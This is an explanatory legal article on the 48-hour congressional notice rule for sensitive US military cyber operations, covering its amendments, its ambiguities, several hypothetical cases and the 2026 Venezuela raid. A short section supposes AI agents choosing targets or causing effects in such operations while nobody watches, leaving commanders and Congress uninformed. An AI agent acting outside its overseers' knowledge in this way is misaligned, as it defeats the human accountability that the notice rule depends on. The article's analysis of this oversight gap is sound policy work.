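# The 48-hour notice to Congress of sensitive military cyber operations, and AI agents that choose and carry out the actions

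## How the military is authorized to conduct cyber operations, and what Congress is told

A military cyber operation is an action that armed forces take in or through computer networks to break into an adversary's systems, disrupt them, or keep an intruder out of friendly ones. In the United States, Cyber Command does most of this work. Secretary of Defense Robert Gates ordered the military to create this headquarters in 2009, and since 2018 it has had the same rank as the regional commands for Europe and the Pacific. Much of the work is secret, but since December 2017 Congress has required the Secretary of Defense to notify it in writing of the riskier operations, which it calls "sensitive military cyber operations", no later than 48 hours afterwards.

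That requirement is section 395 of Title 10 of the United States Code, the title on the armed forces (10 U.S.C. 395). Congress enacted it in the yearly defense law, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), for fiscal 2018 and has amended it through later NDAAs. The Secretary sends the notices to the congressional defense committees, which are the armed services and appropriations committees of the House and the Senate. The notices are classified, so outsiders can read the statute but not the notices.

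### Access and effect

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a short guide by Congress's research staff, an offensive cyber operation projects power by applying force in and through cyberspace, while a defensive one protects the Defense Department's networks or other friendly ones. The two differ in purpose, not location, because defensive operators also work outside the Department's networks. Under the strategy of "defending forward", they try to disrupt hostile activity at its source, which may be a server in a third country. Section 395 covers both kinds, so calling an operation defensive does not exempt it.

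A second distinction, between access and effects, matters more for the later argument. Access is the ability to get into a system and stay there, whether to read what passes through or to wait. An effect is a change in how the system behaves, such as deleted files, a dropped link, or a control panel that shows its operators false readings. Pentagon lawyers treat the two separately. In *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations*, Ney (2020) listed the questions he and his staff asked planners when he was the Defense Department's general counsel. The questions covered how the operators would get into the target system, what effects they would produce inside it, such as a loss of access to data, and then which people and public services would be affected.

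Ney gave an example from Iraq in 2017, when US forces used cyber and space capabilities to disrupt communications to and from an enemy command post. The enemy moved to backup sites that the Americans had not known about, which exposed its whole command network to physical strikes. In this example, access was whatever way in the operators had, and the effect the commander wanted was the disrupted communications.

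An intruder can also hold access for a long time without causing any effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on Cyber Command reports that Lieutenant General William Hartman, then the command's acting head, told senators in 2025 that China had persistent access to American critical infrastructure and had positioned itself there for an attack in a crisis. Using access may also mean losing it, because the target notices and shuts it off. Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA) regularly disagree about this trade-off, since the NSA collects foreign communications and would often rather keep listening. One officer runs both organizations. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd, USA* (January 2026), the nominee for the two posts answered a question about operations that spoil a target for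 intelligence. Rudd called this "gain/loss" decision one of the commander's most critical responsibilities.

Section 395 applies only to an operation "intended to achieve a cyber effect", a phrase Congress did not define. On a plain reading, gaining access to a system and doing nothing further requires no 48-hour notice, however delicate the intrusion. *The Bloody Nose* (Ali, 2019), a law journal article on the section, similarly argued that the law would not change oversight of "operational preparation of the environment", the military's term for groundwork before fighting.

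### Who approves an operation

The President directs the Secretary of Defense, who directs the heads of the combatant commands, including Cyber Command. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff passes communications between them but is not in the chain of command. Rudd told the committee that Cyber Command generally leads when an operation is global or crosses regions, and supports the regional commander when it concerns one region.

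Lawyers reviewing a proposal first look for legal authority. In Ney's account, this starts with the President's power under Article II of the Constitution to direct the armed forces and includes whatever Congress has authorized by statute. The lawyers then check that the Secretary is acting within what the President has approved. Finally, they ask whether any other law prevents the operation.

Few operations would happen on time if the President or the Secretary had to approve each one. Former officials have said that a 2012 Obama administration directive required agencies to agree on significant cyber operations. A classified 2018 directive replaced it and, in Ney's words, allows for "the delegation of well-defined authorities" to the Secretary for time-sensitive operations. Under a delegation, the President or the Secretary lets someone lower down approve operations of a stated kind without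 asking each time. In a hypothetical case, the Secretary might allow the head of Cyber Command to approve, for six months, any operation that knocks out servers belonging to a named criminal group, provided that no hospital or utility shares them.

Delegation speeds up approval, but the officer who approves an operation may now rank well below the Secretary, who must still notify Congress. The Secretary has to learn of the operation before notifying the committees, and both steps must happen within the 48 hours.

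Rudd told the committee that Department policy allows only federal military personnel to conduct operations that involve the planned use of destructive capabilities, including offensive cyber capabilities. Civilians and contractors may support offensive operations that do not involve the planned use of such capabilities.

### Why cyber operations looked like covert action

American law has separate rules for covert action. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* gives the definition as an activity of the US government to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, where the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". The President must approve a covert action in a written document called a finding, unless there is no time to write one, and the House and Senate intelligence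 committees must receive notice. The statute, 50 U.S.C. 3093, exempts "traditional military activities" but does not define the term.

Many military cyber operations closely fit the first half of that description. They aim to change conditions abroad, and operators often route their commands through machines that nobody can trace to the Pentagon, since a target who knows who is attacking can retaliate or complain publicly. Whether such an operation was a covert action therefore depended on the exemption, and in 2018 there was little tradition of military cyber operations to support claiming it.

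*New Authorities for Military Cyber Operations and Surveillance, Including TMA?*, a 2018 analysis on the national security law site Lawfare, distinguishes clandestine operations from covert action. In ordinary Pentagon usage, a clandestine operation is one that the military hopes nobody will detect. It is not covert action, because the government need not deny its role if someone does detect it. If the government intends to conceal its role even after discovery, the operation is covert action unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers traditional military activities, and according to the analysis, an operation that the military alone commands and conducts would probably qualify.

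Some officials disagreed, which held up operations. Chesney (2018), in *The Law of Military Cyber Operations and the New NDAA*, quotes the report in which House and Senate negotiators explained that year's defense bill. The negotiators wrote that doubt about the exemption had caused the Pentagon "difficulties within the interagency in obtaining mission approval", so it had confined itself to operations "that could be conducted overtly on attributable infrastructure without deniability". They did not identify the objectors. Chesney, a law professor who thinks the objection was wrong, could only guess that it came from the State Department, the CIA or the Justice Department, and he presumed that they objected because the technology was new. The public record of this dispute therefore comes almost entirely from people who took the Pentagon's side.

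### What section 394 settled

In 2015, Congress enacted a short provision, then numbered 130g, that directed the Secretary to prepare for cyber operations and, "when appropriately authorized to do so", to conduct them in response to malicious cyber activity by a foreign power. In August 2018, in the NDAA for fiscal 2019, Congress renumbered the provision as 10 U.S.C. 394 and greatly expanded it.

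The U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* contains the current wording. It now makes the Secretary responsible for defending the United States and its allies, including by responding to attacks. Congress also "affirms" that the military may operate in cyberspace "short of hostilities", or in places where no hostilities are under way, for purposes that include preparing the environment, deterrence and information operations. The term "hostilities" comes from the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on sending forces into combat, and neither law defines it. The section also ended the interagency argument by providing that, for purposes of the covert action statute, any clandestine cyber operation by the military "shall be considered a traditional military activity".

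A cyber operation is "clandestine" if the President or the Secretary has authorized it, it is conducted in secret with the intent that it "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly", and it serves one of several broad purposes. It may be part of an approved plan made in anticipation of hostilities, follow a direction from the President or the Secretary, defend against attacks on the United States or the Department's own assets, or support what the military calls information-related capabilities.

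The secrecy clause uses the covert action statute's wording, so "clandestine" in section 394 includes operations that the government plans to deny. The Lawfare analysis criticized the Senate's draft for using the word this way, predicted confusion, and proposed a neutral label such as "covered operations", but Congress kept "clandestine". Readers who assume the usual Pentagon meaning will think that section 394 exempts much less than it does.

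It is not clear that section 394, despite its length, gives the military any new power. Chesney thought that it mostly did not, and that its purpose was to rebut the argument that the Defense Department was barred from deniable operations outside combat zones. Ney gave it more weight, as one of several statutes that mean the President need not rely on Article II alone. The wording favors Chesney, because "when appropriately authorized" implies that the authority must come from elsewhere.

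Congress did grant authority in a neighboring provision of the 2018 act. It let Cyber Command take "appropriate and proportional action" in foreign cyberspace against a campaign of attacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran, once the President and the Secretary of Defense had found that such a campaign was under way.

### What Congress is told

A clandestine cyber operation that meets section 394's definition does not need the signed presidential finding that a covert action requires, even if the government intends to deny the operation forever. The Secretary's approval is enough. The Secretary reports to the defense committees, not the intelligence committees, and Congress may first learn of the operation from a notice sent after the fact. Section 395 exempts covert actions, so the two reporting channels do not overlap.

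Congress knew that military operations were slipping past the older system. The Lawfare analysis describes "an oversight gap of sorts" that legislators began to close with quarterly briefings and later narrowed with the 48-hour notice. Three duties now fall on the Secretary:

| Law | What the defense committees receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Section 395 | Written notice of a sensitive military cyber operation | Within 48 hours after the operation |
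| Section 396 | Written notice that the military has used an approved cyber capability as a weapon, plus results of legal reviews of such weapons | Within 48 hours after the use; review results quarterly |
| Section 484 | A briefing on military cyber operations in the previous quarter | Every three months |

The first duty covers only some operations, depending on the target, the intended effect and a set of risk ratings, which officials normally work out while they plan. The U.S. Code places one of those ratings, the likelihood of political retaliation, in the "concept of operations", the planning document that describes a proposed operation.

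### AI agents

An AI agent is a program that runs on an AI model, receives a goal, and chooses and carries out the steps itself. If someone asks an agent to find an hour when six colleagues can meet, it may read their calendars, see that one of them is travelling, email her to ask her time zone, book a room and send the invitations. The person who made the request did not specify any of these steps, and may learn about the email only when the traveller mentions it. Some organizations keep a human in the loop, which means that a person must approve an action before it takes effect. In this example, the agent would draft the email and wait for approval before sending it.

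In the NDAA for fiscal 2023, Congress directed Cyber Command to write a five-year plan for adopting AI, which it delivered in early 2024. The senators who questioned Rudd wanted faster adoption. He answered that he would give priority to AI that "augments human decision-making" and improves speed and scale. Those two aims conflict when the speed comes from removing the human decision. The policy on who may conduct destructive operations offers little guidance on this, because its categories are soldiers, civilians and contractors, and none of them covers an AI agent.

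When a soldier chooses each step of an operation, at least one person knows what is happening. The soldier can tell his commander, who can tell the Secretary in time for a 48-hour notice. An agent with a goal and a set of permissions may choose a target or cause an effect while nobody is watching, and people may not read its log until days later. The Secretary cannot notify Congress until someone tells him what happened, so each case under section 395 raises the question of who knew what the agent did, and when.

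## The text of the 48-hour rule and its amendments

The rule began as a separate House bill. On June 7, 2017, Mac Thornberry, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, introduced U.S. Congress' *H. R. 2807* (2017). His co-sponsors were Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, and the two leaders of its subcommittee on emerging threats, Elise Stefanik and James Langevin. The bill already contained the core requirement of today's section 395, written notice within 48 hours.

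The sponsors gave their reasons in a press release, House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Smith, Thornberry, Langevin, and Stefanik Introduce Bipartisan Cyber Oversight Legislation*. Smith said they had learned from overseeing "more traditional DOD sensitive activities outside of areas of active hostilities". Federal News Network took this as a reference to a 2014 measure that requires briefings on counterterrorism operations, including missions to capture or kill someone. Chesney (2017) made the same comparison in *The NDAA FY'18's Cyber Provisions*. The comparison is reasonable because either a raid or a cyber operation in a country where the United States is not fighting can cause a crisis that Congress has to deal with.

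According to CyberScoop's *Proposed bill would make DOD tell Congress*, the bill put into law a disclosure process that already existed informally. The bill gave Congress no power to approve or stop anything.

The sponsors planned to add the bill to the annual defense act, according to Washington Examiner's *Bill requires Pentagon to report cyber operations outside of war zones*, and they did so within weeks. Drafts of the act from the U.S. House of Representatives (2017) include the notice provision by June 21, and it is section 1641 in the House text of June 28. ProPublica's *H.R.2807* (2017) lists no major action on the separate bill after July 17. The provision became law on December 12, 2017, as section 1631 of the NDAA for fiscal 2018 (U.S. Congress' *H. R. 2810*), which added it to title 10 as section 130j.

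The enacted text was narrower than the June bill. The bill had also covered operations that a foreign partner carried out with the American military, but the final text dropped the reference to foreign partners. Negotiators also changed "effects" to "cyber effects" and widened the wartime exemption to include places where the United States had declared hostilities.

In August 2018 Congress moved section 130j into the chapter on cyber matters and renumbered it 395, placing it directly after the provision on authorities for cyber operations. Congress also corrected a cross-reference to the covert action statute but did not change the definition.

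### The definition in 2017, 2019 and 2021

Congress has rewritten the definition twice, in the NDAAs for fiscal 2020 and fiscal 2021.

| | December 2017 | December 2019 | January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The armed forces | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Kind of operation | Offensive, or defensive outside the Defense Department's networks against an ongoing or imminent threat | Offensive or defensive | Unchanged |
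| Intended effect | Cyber effects outside certain places | Unchanged | A cyber effect against a country, including its armed forces and proxies, or a foreign terrorist organization |
| Wartime exemption | Places where US forces are in hostilities, or where the United States has declared them | Unchanged | Targets with which US forces are in hostilities that the United States has publicly acknowledged |
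| Risk | No test | One of five risk findings | One of the five findings, or the Secretary's choice |

The 2019 amendment widened the definition in one respect and narrowed it in another, as Chesney (2019) explained in *Military Cyber Operations* two days before the amendment became law. Until then, a defensive operation counted only if it took place outside the Department's own networks and aimed to defeat an ongoing or imminent threat. Congress deleted that limit. Chesney at first doubted that the deletion would matter, because defenders working outside the Department's networks can nearly always point to some threat, and work inside those networks rarely affects anyone else. He then described a case in which it would matter. Defenders leave a tempting file on a Pentagon server, and a spy steals it and opens it on his own machine, where it runs code. The defenders never left their own network,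 but they caused an effect abroad. A lawyer could have argued that the 2017 wording required no notice of this operation, but the 2019 amendment removed that argument.

The narrowing affected many more operations. Under the 2017 definition, even a trivial operation needed a notice if it met the other tests. The 2019 amendment limited notices to operations that the military had found to carry a "medium or high" level of at least one of five kinds of risk, which excluded low-risk operations. Chesney suggested that truly low-risk operations "might have been clogging the notification pipeline" and wasting the time of both the military and the committees. He inferred this from Congress's decision to pass the amendment, and said he was only speculating. Outsiders cannot count classified notices, and nobody has publicly shown that there was a backlog.

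The list of five risks seems to have a gap, though he thought it had no obvious ones. It includes political retaliation, but an ally that finds American operators on a server in its territory may instead complain and stop sharing intelligence. A member of Congress would want to hear about that too.

The 2021 amendment made the notice requirement depend on an operation's target instead of its location. The only published explanation from the time seems to be Army Times' *Which NDAA cyber provisions have the most impact for DoD* (2020). According to the article, the notice now applies when a high-risk operation targets a foreign government, a group acting for one, or a foreign terrorist organization, and the United States is not in conflict with the target. Chesney told the reporter it was hard to compare the old scope with the new, "since the triggers are so different". He guessed that someone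 thought the old rule was too broad, too narrow, or both.

The old and new texts are hard to compare because each can cover operations that the other exempts. Suppose American forces are openly fighting a terrorist group in one country, and Cyber Command wipes the group's server in another country, which is at peace. The operation could require a notice under the 2017 and 2019 location tests because its effect fell outside the war zone. It does not require one under the 2021 text because the United States is in acknowledged hostilities with the group. Now suppose a third country has advisers inside the war zone, and Cyber Command cuts their communications. The old text exempted this operation because of where it happened. The new text covers it because the United States is not fighting the advisers' government.

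The edition of the U.S. Code's *Title 10* that the Government Publishing Office signed in August 2025 shows no amendment to section 395 after January 1, 2021. Later changes are harder to rule out because PolicyRisk's *§395 Notification Requirements for Sensitive Military Cyber Operations*, a copy from April 2026, reproduces a release of the Code that leaves out Public Law 119-60, the NDAA for fiscal 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). The fiscal 2027 bill, U.S. Congress' *H. R. 8800* (2026), came out of committee in June 2026. The January 2021 wording is therefore the latest that can be confirmed from these editions of the Code.

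### The elements of the current text

Section 395 covers only operations "conducted under this title", meaning title 10, the law of the armed forces. Intelligence work under other laws is reported to the intelligence committees. One officer heads both Cyber Command and the NSA, so two teams under that officer could break into the same server, and only one of the operations could require notice to the defense committees.

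To fall under the rule, an operation must also be carried out by the armed forces. If Cyber Command found a weakness in a hostile network, wrote the tool, and handed both to an allied service that launched the attack, the June 2017 bill would have covered the operation, but the enacted text probably does not. In 2017 Chesney paraphrased this element as "carried out entirely by the armed forces". The word "entirely" is his, so it is arguable whether the rule covers a joint operation in which Americans do half the work.

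The operation must be "intended to achieve a cyber effect", which excludes accidental effects and operations meant only to gain access. If operators trying to copy files accidentally crash a hospital's records system, the effect is serious, but on a plain reading the Secretary owes no 48-hour notice. The defense committees may still learn of it, because section 394 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary to include all military cyber operations in the quarterly briefing.

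The effect must be "against" a country or a foreign terrorist organization. A country includes its armed forces and "the proxy forces of that country located elsewhere". That phrase fits a militia abroad that a government arms and directs. It fits a hacking crew less well, particularly one that works from the sponsoring country's own capital, although an operation against such a crew might count as one against the country itself. Congress did not specify whether an operation against a private company can count as one against its country. Section 395 does not define "foreign terrorist organization" or refer to the State Department's formal list of that name.

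The exemption for open war applies only when the armed forces are in hostilities with the target and the United States has publicly acknowledged it. The law is easy to misread because it states this as a pair of negatives, requiring notice if there are no hostilities or if the government has not acknowledged them. The 2017 version required only that hostilities exist in the place concerned, so until 2021 the Pentagon was also exempt from giving notice in a secret war. The law still does not define "hostilities", and presidents have read the word narrowly.

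Next comes risk. The operation must be one that "is determined to" meet at least one of these descriptions:

- It has a medium or high collateral effects estimate, which is a forecast of harm to people or systems other than the target.
- It has a medium or high "intelligence gain or loss".
- It has a medium or high probability of political retaliation, according to the political-military assessment in the concept of operations.
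- It has a medium or high probability of detection when the planners do not intend detection.
- It will "result in medium or high collateral effects".

A single medium or high rating is enough, so an operation that will almost certainly stay hidden and harm no bystander still needs a notice if planners expect a medium chance of retaliation. The intelligence rating covers both gains and losses, so an operation qualifies if it would bring in a great deal of new intelligence or expose a good source. Congress did not define "medium" or "high". Chesney noticed the "play in the joints" between low and medium, and worried that some officials would read the exclusion of low-risk operations too broadly.

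An operation that meets none of these findings can still qualify if it "is a matter the Secretary determines to be appropriate". Chesney's account of the 2019 amendment lists only the five findings, so Congress probably added this clause in 2021. The Secretary's determination replaces only the risk finding, so the operation must still come from the armed forces and aim at an effect against a listed kind of target. The clause is an odd fit for a reporting duty because the Secretary can tell Congress about a low-risk operation without a statute, and the clause does not require him to do so.

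The rule has two exceptions. One covers training exercises, as long as every nation where the intended effects will occur has consented. If Cyber Command and an ally practise on a test network in the ally's territory, the rule requires no notice. The exception does not apply if they also intend to affect machines in a country that has not consented.

The other exception is for covert action. Section 394 took clandestine military cyber operations out of that category in 2018, so the exception now covers little of what the military does on its own authority.

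### Who decides, and what counts as one operation

The rule defines a sensitive military cyber operation as "an action" of a listed kind, and the list contains only offensive and defensive cyber operations. This definition is nearly circular and gives no guidance on how large an action is. Suppose a team takes down forty servers belonging to a foreign army, two a day for twenty days. If that is one operation, the 48 hours begin after the last server goes down, nearly three weeks after the first. If it is forty operations, the first notice is due on the third day. The Secretary must also send notice "promptly", which discourages waiting but sets no earlier deadline.

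The choice also affects the risk ratings. A planner could honestly rate each server as low risk and the whole series as medium, because a foreign army might ignore one failure but not forty. Congress gets notice only if the series is rated as a whole. This problem grows when software divides up the work.

The passive phrase "is determined to" does not specify who makes the finding. It could be, for example, the planner who drafts the concept of operations, the commander who approves it or the Secretary. The alternative to the five findings, a few lines later, is a matter that "the Secretary determines" to be appropriate. Since Congress named the Secretary there, the natural inference is that someone below him may make the risk findings. That is practical, because a Secretary cannot rate every operation. But if the findings are delegated, the officer who wants to run the operation may also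 control the rating that decides whether Congress is notified within two days.

The phrase also leaves open when the determination is made. Most of the ratings are part of planning, and the retaliation rating has to come from the assessment in the concept of operations. The statute specifies no document or time for the others. Suppose planners rate the chance of detection as low, but the target's engineers find the intrusion within an hour. If the rating is fixed at approval, no notice is due. On another reading, an officer who reviews the operation the next morning and concludes that detection had been likely makes the determination then. Neither reading does much about an operation that nobody rated, since nobody has "determined" it to be risky.

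Chesney remarked in passing that the two findings on collateral effects "seem to be the same". They overlap, but Congress worded them differently. An operation can "have" a medium or high estimate before it begins, because an estimate is a prediction. The finding that an operation will "result in" medium or high collateral effects may instead concern the effects that actually occur.

For example, an operation with a low estimate might target a military email server that turns out to share its power controls with a regional ambulance dispatcher, and the dispatcher goes down for a day. If both findings are forecasts, the ambulance outage does not trigger notice. If the last finding describes results, it does. The second reading gives each finding a separate role, which lawyers normally prefer when they read a list. It would also serve the law's purpose better, since members of Congress presumably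 care more about surprises than about harm that planners foresaw and accepted.

One weakness of the results reading is that "is determined to" can introduce a prediction as easily as a report. Chesney's own paraphrase was a determination that the operation "will have" such effects. The reading also fits badly with the deadline, because the 48 hours run from the operation, not from the discovery of harm, and Congress made no provision for late discovery. If the damage comes to light on the fifth day, the deadline has passed before anyone could know that a notice was due.

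### Four operations run by people

Suppose a foreign army's intelligence service keeps its hacking tools on a rented server, and a Cyber Command team breaks in and erases them. The armed forces carried out the operation and intended an effect, the target is part of a country's armed forces, and the United States is at peace with that country. Planners rated the risk of political retaliation medium and everything else low. The Secretary must therefore send written notice within 48 hours. If the analyst who wrote the political-military assessment had rated that risk low, the committees would have had to wait for the quarterly briefing.

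The same team gets into the system that schedules cranes at one of that country's naval ports and installs a small program that does nothing until someone sends it a command. Planners think the port's engineers may well find it and that the government would be furious. Those two risks are rated high, but on the plain reading the ratings don't matter yet, because the team has only gained access. No 48-hour notice is required. If a commander later sends the command and the cranes stop, that action does require notice.

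A ransomware gang works for money and has no tie to any government. Cyber Command knocks out its servers, which sit in a commercial data center alongside a clinic's patient records, and planners rate the likely collateral effects as high. The 2019 text required a notice for this operation because the effect fell outside a war zone and the risk was high enough. Since 2021 no notice has been required, because the gang is not a country, a proxy or a terrorist organization. The clause on the Secretary's choice does not restore the requirement, because it replaces only the risk finding. Army Times drew the same conclusion about for-profit ransomware groups when the amendment passed.

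This result is hard to defend on the sponsors' original reasoning, because the clinic's patients are in at least as much danger as if the server had belonged to an army. It also makes the notice requirement depend on the gang's relationship with a government. Many criminal hackers live in countries whose police leave them alone as long as they pick foreign victims. If that toleration made them "proxy forces", the notice requirement would apply. But the ordinary meaning of "proxy" requires more, something like acting on the government's behalf, and the evidence for that is usually limited and secret.

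Suppose American troops have been fighting a terrorist group for years, as the President has said publicly. Cyber Command deletes the group's recruiting site from a server in a country that doesn't know about the operation, and planners rate the chance of detection as high. The 48-hour notice is not required, because the United States has acknowledged hostilities with the target. This is true even though the hosting country is at peace with the United States and may be angry. Notice would be required if planners also meant the operation to affect that country, but they would seldom say so.

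### Preparing for a war that has not started

Ali, a Marine Corps lawyer, wrote *The Bloody Nose* in response to reports in early 2018 that the United States was considering a limited strike on North Korea. He argued that section 395 often would not require notice of the cyber operations that come just before such a strike. His argument covers operations that cause effects, so it goes beyond the point that access is not an effect.

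Ali's main example is a President who orders airstrikes and a landing against a hypothetical country. Troops gather off its coast, and cyber units then disrupt its air defenses to reduce the danger to pilots. The strike goes ahead, and the government announces it afterwards. Ali concluded that the cyber operation needed no 48-hour notice and would appear only in the quarterly briefing.

He was working from the 2017 definition, which exempted effects in a place where American forces were in hostilities. The War Powers Resolution applies to hostilities and to situations where involvement in them is clearly imminent, so he concluded that an imminent war in a place counted as hostilities there. He also argued that a cyber operation does not by itself amount to hostilities, because the resolution is about sending members of the armed forces into danger, not about using a capability from a distance.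 The status of a cyber operation supporting a landing would therefore depend on the status of the landing, and approved plans and troop movements would prove that the landing was imminent.

Ali thought some preparation for war still requires notice. In another of his examples, the President worries that hostile politicians may take power in the hypothetical country and orders planning for a possible war. The military begins to interfere with the country's command network. Ali thought this required notice because a war that planners merely expect is too abstract for his exemption to apply. His exemption therefore covered the last stretch before the fighting, when an operation is most likely to be important.

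The 2021 text undoes most of this argument. Congress removed the reference to place, though Ali could restate the point by treating an imminent war with a country as involvement in hostilities with that country. That was the weakest step, because the War Powers Resolution lists hostilities and imminent involvement in hostilities separately, which suggests that the first does not include the second. The new requirement that the government publicly acknowledge the hostilities is a larger obstacle. Before a surprise attack the government has acknowledged nothing, and it disrupts the radar first to keep the attack secret. Even if imminent hostilities count, the operation is therefore no longer exempt, and the Secretary must notify Congress if its risk is rated medium or high, as an attack on a country's air defenses surely would be.

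There may be a way around this, depending on when the acknowledgment has to come. Say the radar operation ends at 1:30 on a Tuesday morning, the bombs fall at 2:00, and the President speaks on television at 6:00. The notice is due by 1:30 on Thursday morning. If a lawyer applies the exemption as of the time of the operation, nobody had acknowledged any hostilities, so the Pentagon must give notice. If he applies it as of the deadline, the President's speech has removed the duty, and Congress would not learn about the cyber operation until months later. The text refers to involvement that "has not been acknowledged publicly", without saying as of when. Using the time of the operation is the better reading, because the definition describes the operation itself, and an operation should not stop being sensitive because of a later speech. But the Pentagon applies the definition in private and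 could take the other view.

Ali's point about access still holds. In his last example the military only listens to opposition leaders' conversations, and he put that under general intelligence oversight, outside section 395. A dormant program like the one in the port is a harder case, between listening and causing an effect, but it too is better read as outside the section. The Army manual that Ali quotes does count "manipulate" among the effects of cyber operations and defines it as controlling or changing an adversary's information or systems to serve the commander's aims, and a dormant program changes the system, if only by adding a file. Someone could also say that planting the program is itself "intended to achieve" an effect, because its whole purpose is a later one. But both arguments would cover too many operations. Nearly every intrusion leaves something behind, and if that were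 enough, the requirement of an effect would exclude almost nothing. The 2021 amendment kept the requirement, so the military can get into systems years ahead and stay there, the preparation that matters most in a long rivalry, without a 48-hour notice.

### The written procedures

Section 395 also requires the Secretary to write procedures for complying with the notice rule and submit them to the defense committees. The procedures must be consistent with national security and "the protection of operational integrity". The Secretary must tell the committees in writing of any change to them at least 14 days before it takes effect.

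These procedures could settle much of what the definition leaves open, including which officer assigns the risk ratings, whether a rating can change after the operation, and when a series of actions is over. They cannot narrow the statute, but they may in practice control where it has no rule. Congress did not require the Department to publish them.

The 14 days give the committees time to read a change, question officials and object. The committees cannot veto the change, and Congress could not realistically pass a new statute in two weeks. The warning does help the committees press the Department in time by other means, such as its budget. But the duty applies only to changes in the written procedures. If officials begin to interpret an existing phrase differently, for instance by calling a chance of detection low when they used to call it medium, they can plausibly say that no procedure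 has changed.

The committees must also make sure that their own rules for classified information are good enough to protect the notices. If a sensitive operation becomes public without authorization, the Secretary must make sure, as far as practicable, that the committees hear of it immediately. This notice may be oral, but a written notice must follow within 48 hours of it.

In 2019 Congress required the Secretary or his designee to sign the written notice of a leaked operation. It did not add a signature requirement for the ordinary notice after an operation. For that notice, the statute requires only "notice in writing" and does not prescribe the contents.

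## A human-run operation under the rule: Venezuela, January 2026

Before dawn on January 3, 2026, American special operations troops flew into Caracas, seized President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, and took them to New York to face drug charges. Operation Absolute Resolve, as the military named the raid, involved more than 150 aircraft. Commanders planned it for months and followed it as it happened, and officials said afterwards that Cyber Command had contributed. Because people were in charge throughout, any difficulty in applying section 395 comes from the law's wording and from secrecy.

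### Who turned off the lights

At a press conference later that day, President Trump attributed the darkness in Caracas to "a certain expertise that we have", Defense One (2026) reported. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Space Command, Cyber Command and "other members of the interagency" had layered effects to open a path for the troops as they neared Venezuelan airspace. Neither man said outright that a cyberattack had cut the power, and Trump later credited a "discombobulator". A widely cited news report made a firmer claim, relying on unnamed people briefed on the matter. Neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command had publicly confirmed it when CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* appeared.

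The physical damage is much better documented. Videos and photographs posted from January 5 onwards show bullet holes, wrecked equipment and oil leaks at two Caracas substations, and damage and fires still burning at a third, inside the Fuerte Tiuna military base. The Venezuelan government blamed missiles and said several transmission lines had gone out of service. Grid engineers, security specialists and former officers who reviewed the material told CyberScoop that this damage was enough to explain the outages. Patrick Miller, who runs a grid security firm, asked why an attacker who planned to shoot at the substations would also need a cyberattack.

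The length of the outages suggests that the attack was not purely digital. Experts would expect power to return within minutes after a purely digital attack. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer whose team was working in the country, said that the affected areas lost power for a couple of hours and that there was never a widespread blackout.

None of this rules out a cyber operation. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, thought cyber operators might have cut the power first so that more missiles got through, and that the missiles might then have kept it off. Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) reported that the equipment was so old that even a limited cyber operation could have worked. *Layered Ambiguity*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, attributed the blackout to jamming and graphite bombs, "possibly" combined with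 cyber effects. By late January officials were saying more about the role of cyber and electronic warfare, though many details remained classified, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Wake of Venezuela, Nonkinetic Effects 'at the Forefront'*. Otto's *Pentagon cyber chief* (2026) was still repeating the experts' doubts in September.

This uncertainty affects whether section 395 required notice. Montgomery and Earl Shockley, a former grid engineer, thought American operators might have watched the Venezuelan grid for months to learn where a strike would do most harm. If Cyber Command did only that, it gained access without causing an effect, and the Secretary did not have to give 48-hour notice. If it blinded a radar for ten minutes, it caused an effect. If one of Caine's "other members of the interagency" blinded the radar, the operation falls outside the section because the armed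 forces did not carry it out.

Caine credited Cyber Command with "effects", a word that can mean many things in the military. Cyber Command probably disrupted something on the way to Caracas, whether or not that was the power supply. Planners are also unlikely to have rated every risk low for an attack on a government. The covert action exception would not have helped the Pentagon, because the administration never meant to hide its role in the raid, and section 394 would have ruled the exception out anyway.

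### What Congress was told

The administration told Congress nothing in advance. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the day after the raid that Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said he had asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio directly whether the military buildup in the region would lead to attacks on Venezuelan territory, and that Rubio had said no. According to The Washington Times (2026), Rubio explained that the troops had waited night after night for the right conditions, so he could hardly phone members to say something might happen within 15 days. The White House also feared leaks.

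House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Rubio first phoned him at 4 a.m., and Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said that Rubio had tried to reach him after the raid began. Late on Saturday morning the administration sent key members a short written notice that the President had approved a "military operation in Venezuela".

On Monday, January 5, the President sent the separate report that the War Powers Resolution requires within 48 hours. The database entry for it, Reiss Center on Law and Security's *Report 20260105A* (2026), quotes his description of "targeted and limited military strikes" and lists no classified annex. That night Caine and the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, gave a classified briefing to the "Gang of Eight" (the party leaders of both chambers and the heads of the intelligence committees) and the leaders of the armed services and foreign affairs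 committees (The Washington Times, 2026).

None of these accounts mentions a notice under section 395. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Capture of Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro* (2026) does not mention one either, although it records that some members complained about the lack of prior notification. The public record would look the same whether Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had sent a full account on Sunday or had sent nothing, because a member who had read a classified notice could not say so.

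The messages on record would be poor substitutes for the written notice that section 395 requires. The Monday briefing was oral and included the leaders of only two of the four congressional defense committees. It also came too late if the cyber operation ended when the troops left, before Saturday's press conference, because the notice was then due before Monday night. The Saturday notice was in writing and on time, and section 395 does not prescribe what a notice must contain. But the passage that the Inquirer quoted does not mention a cyber operation, and the "key members" may not have come from all four committees.

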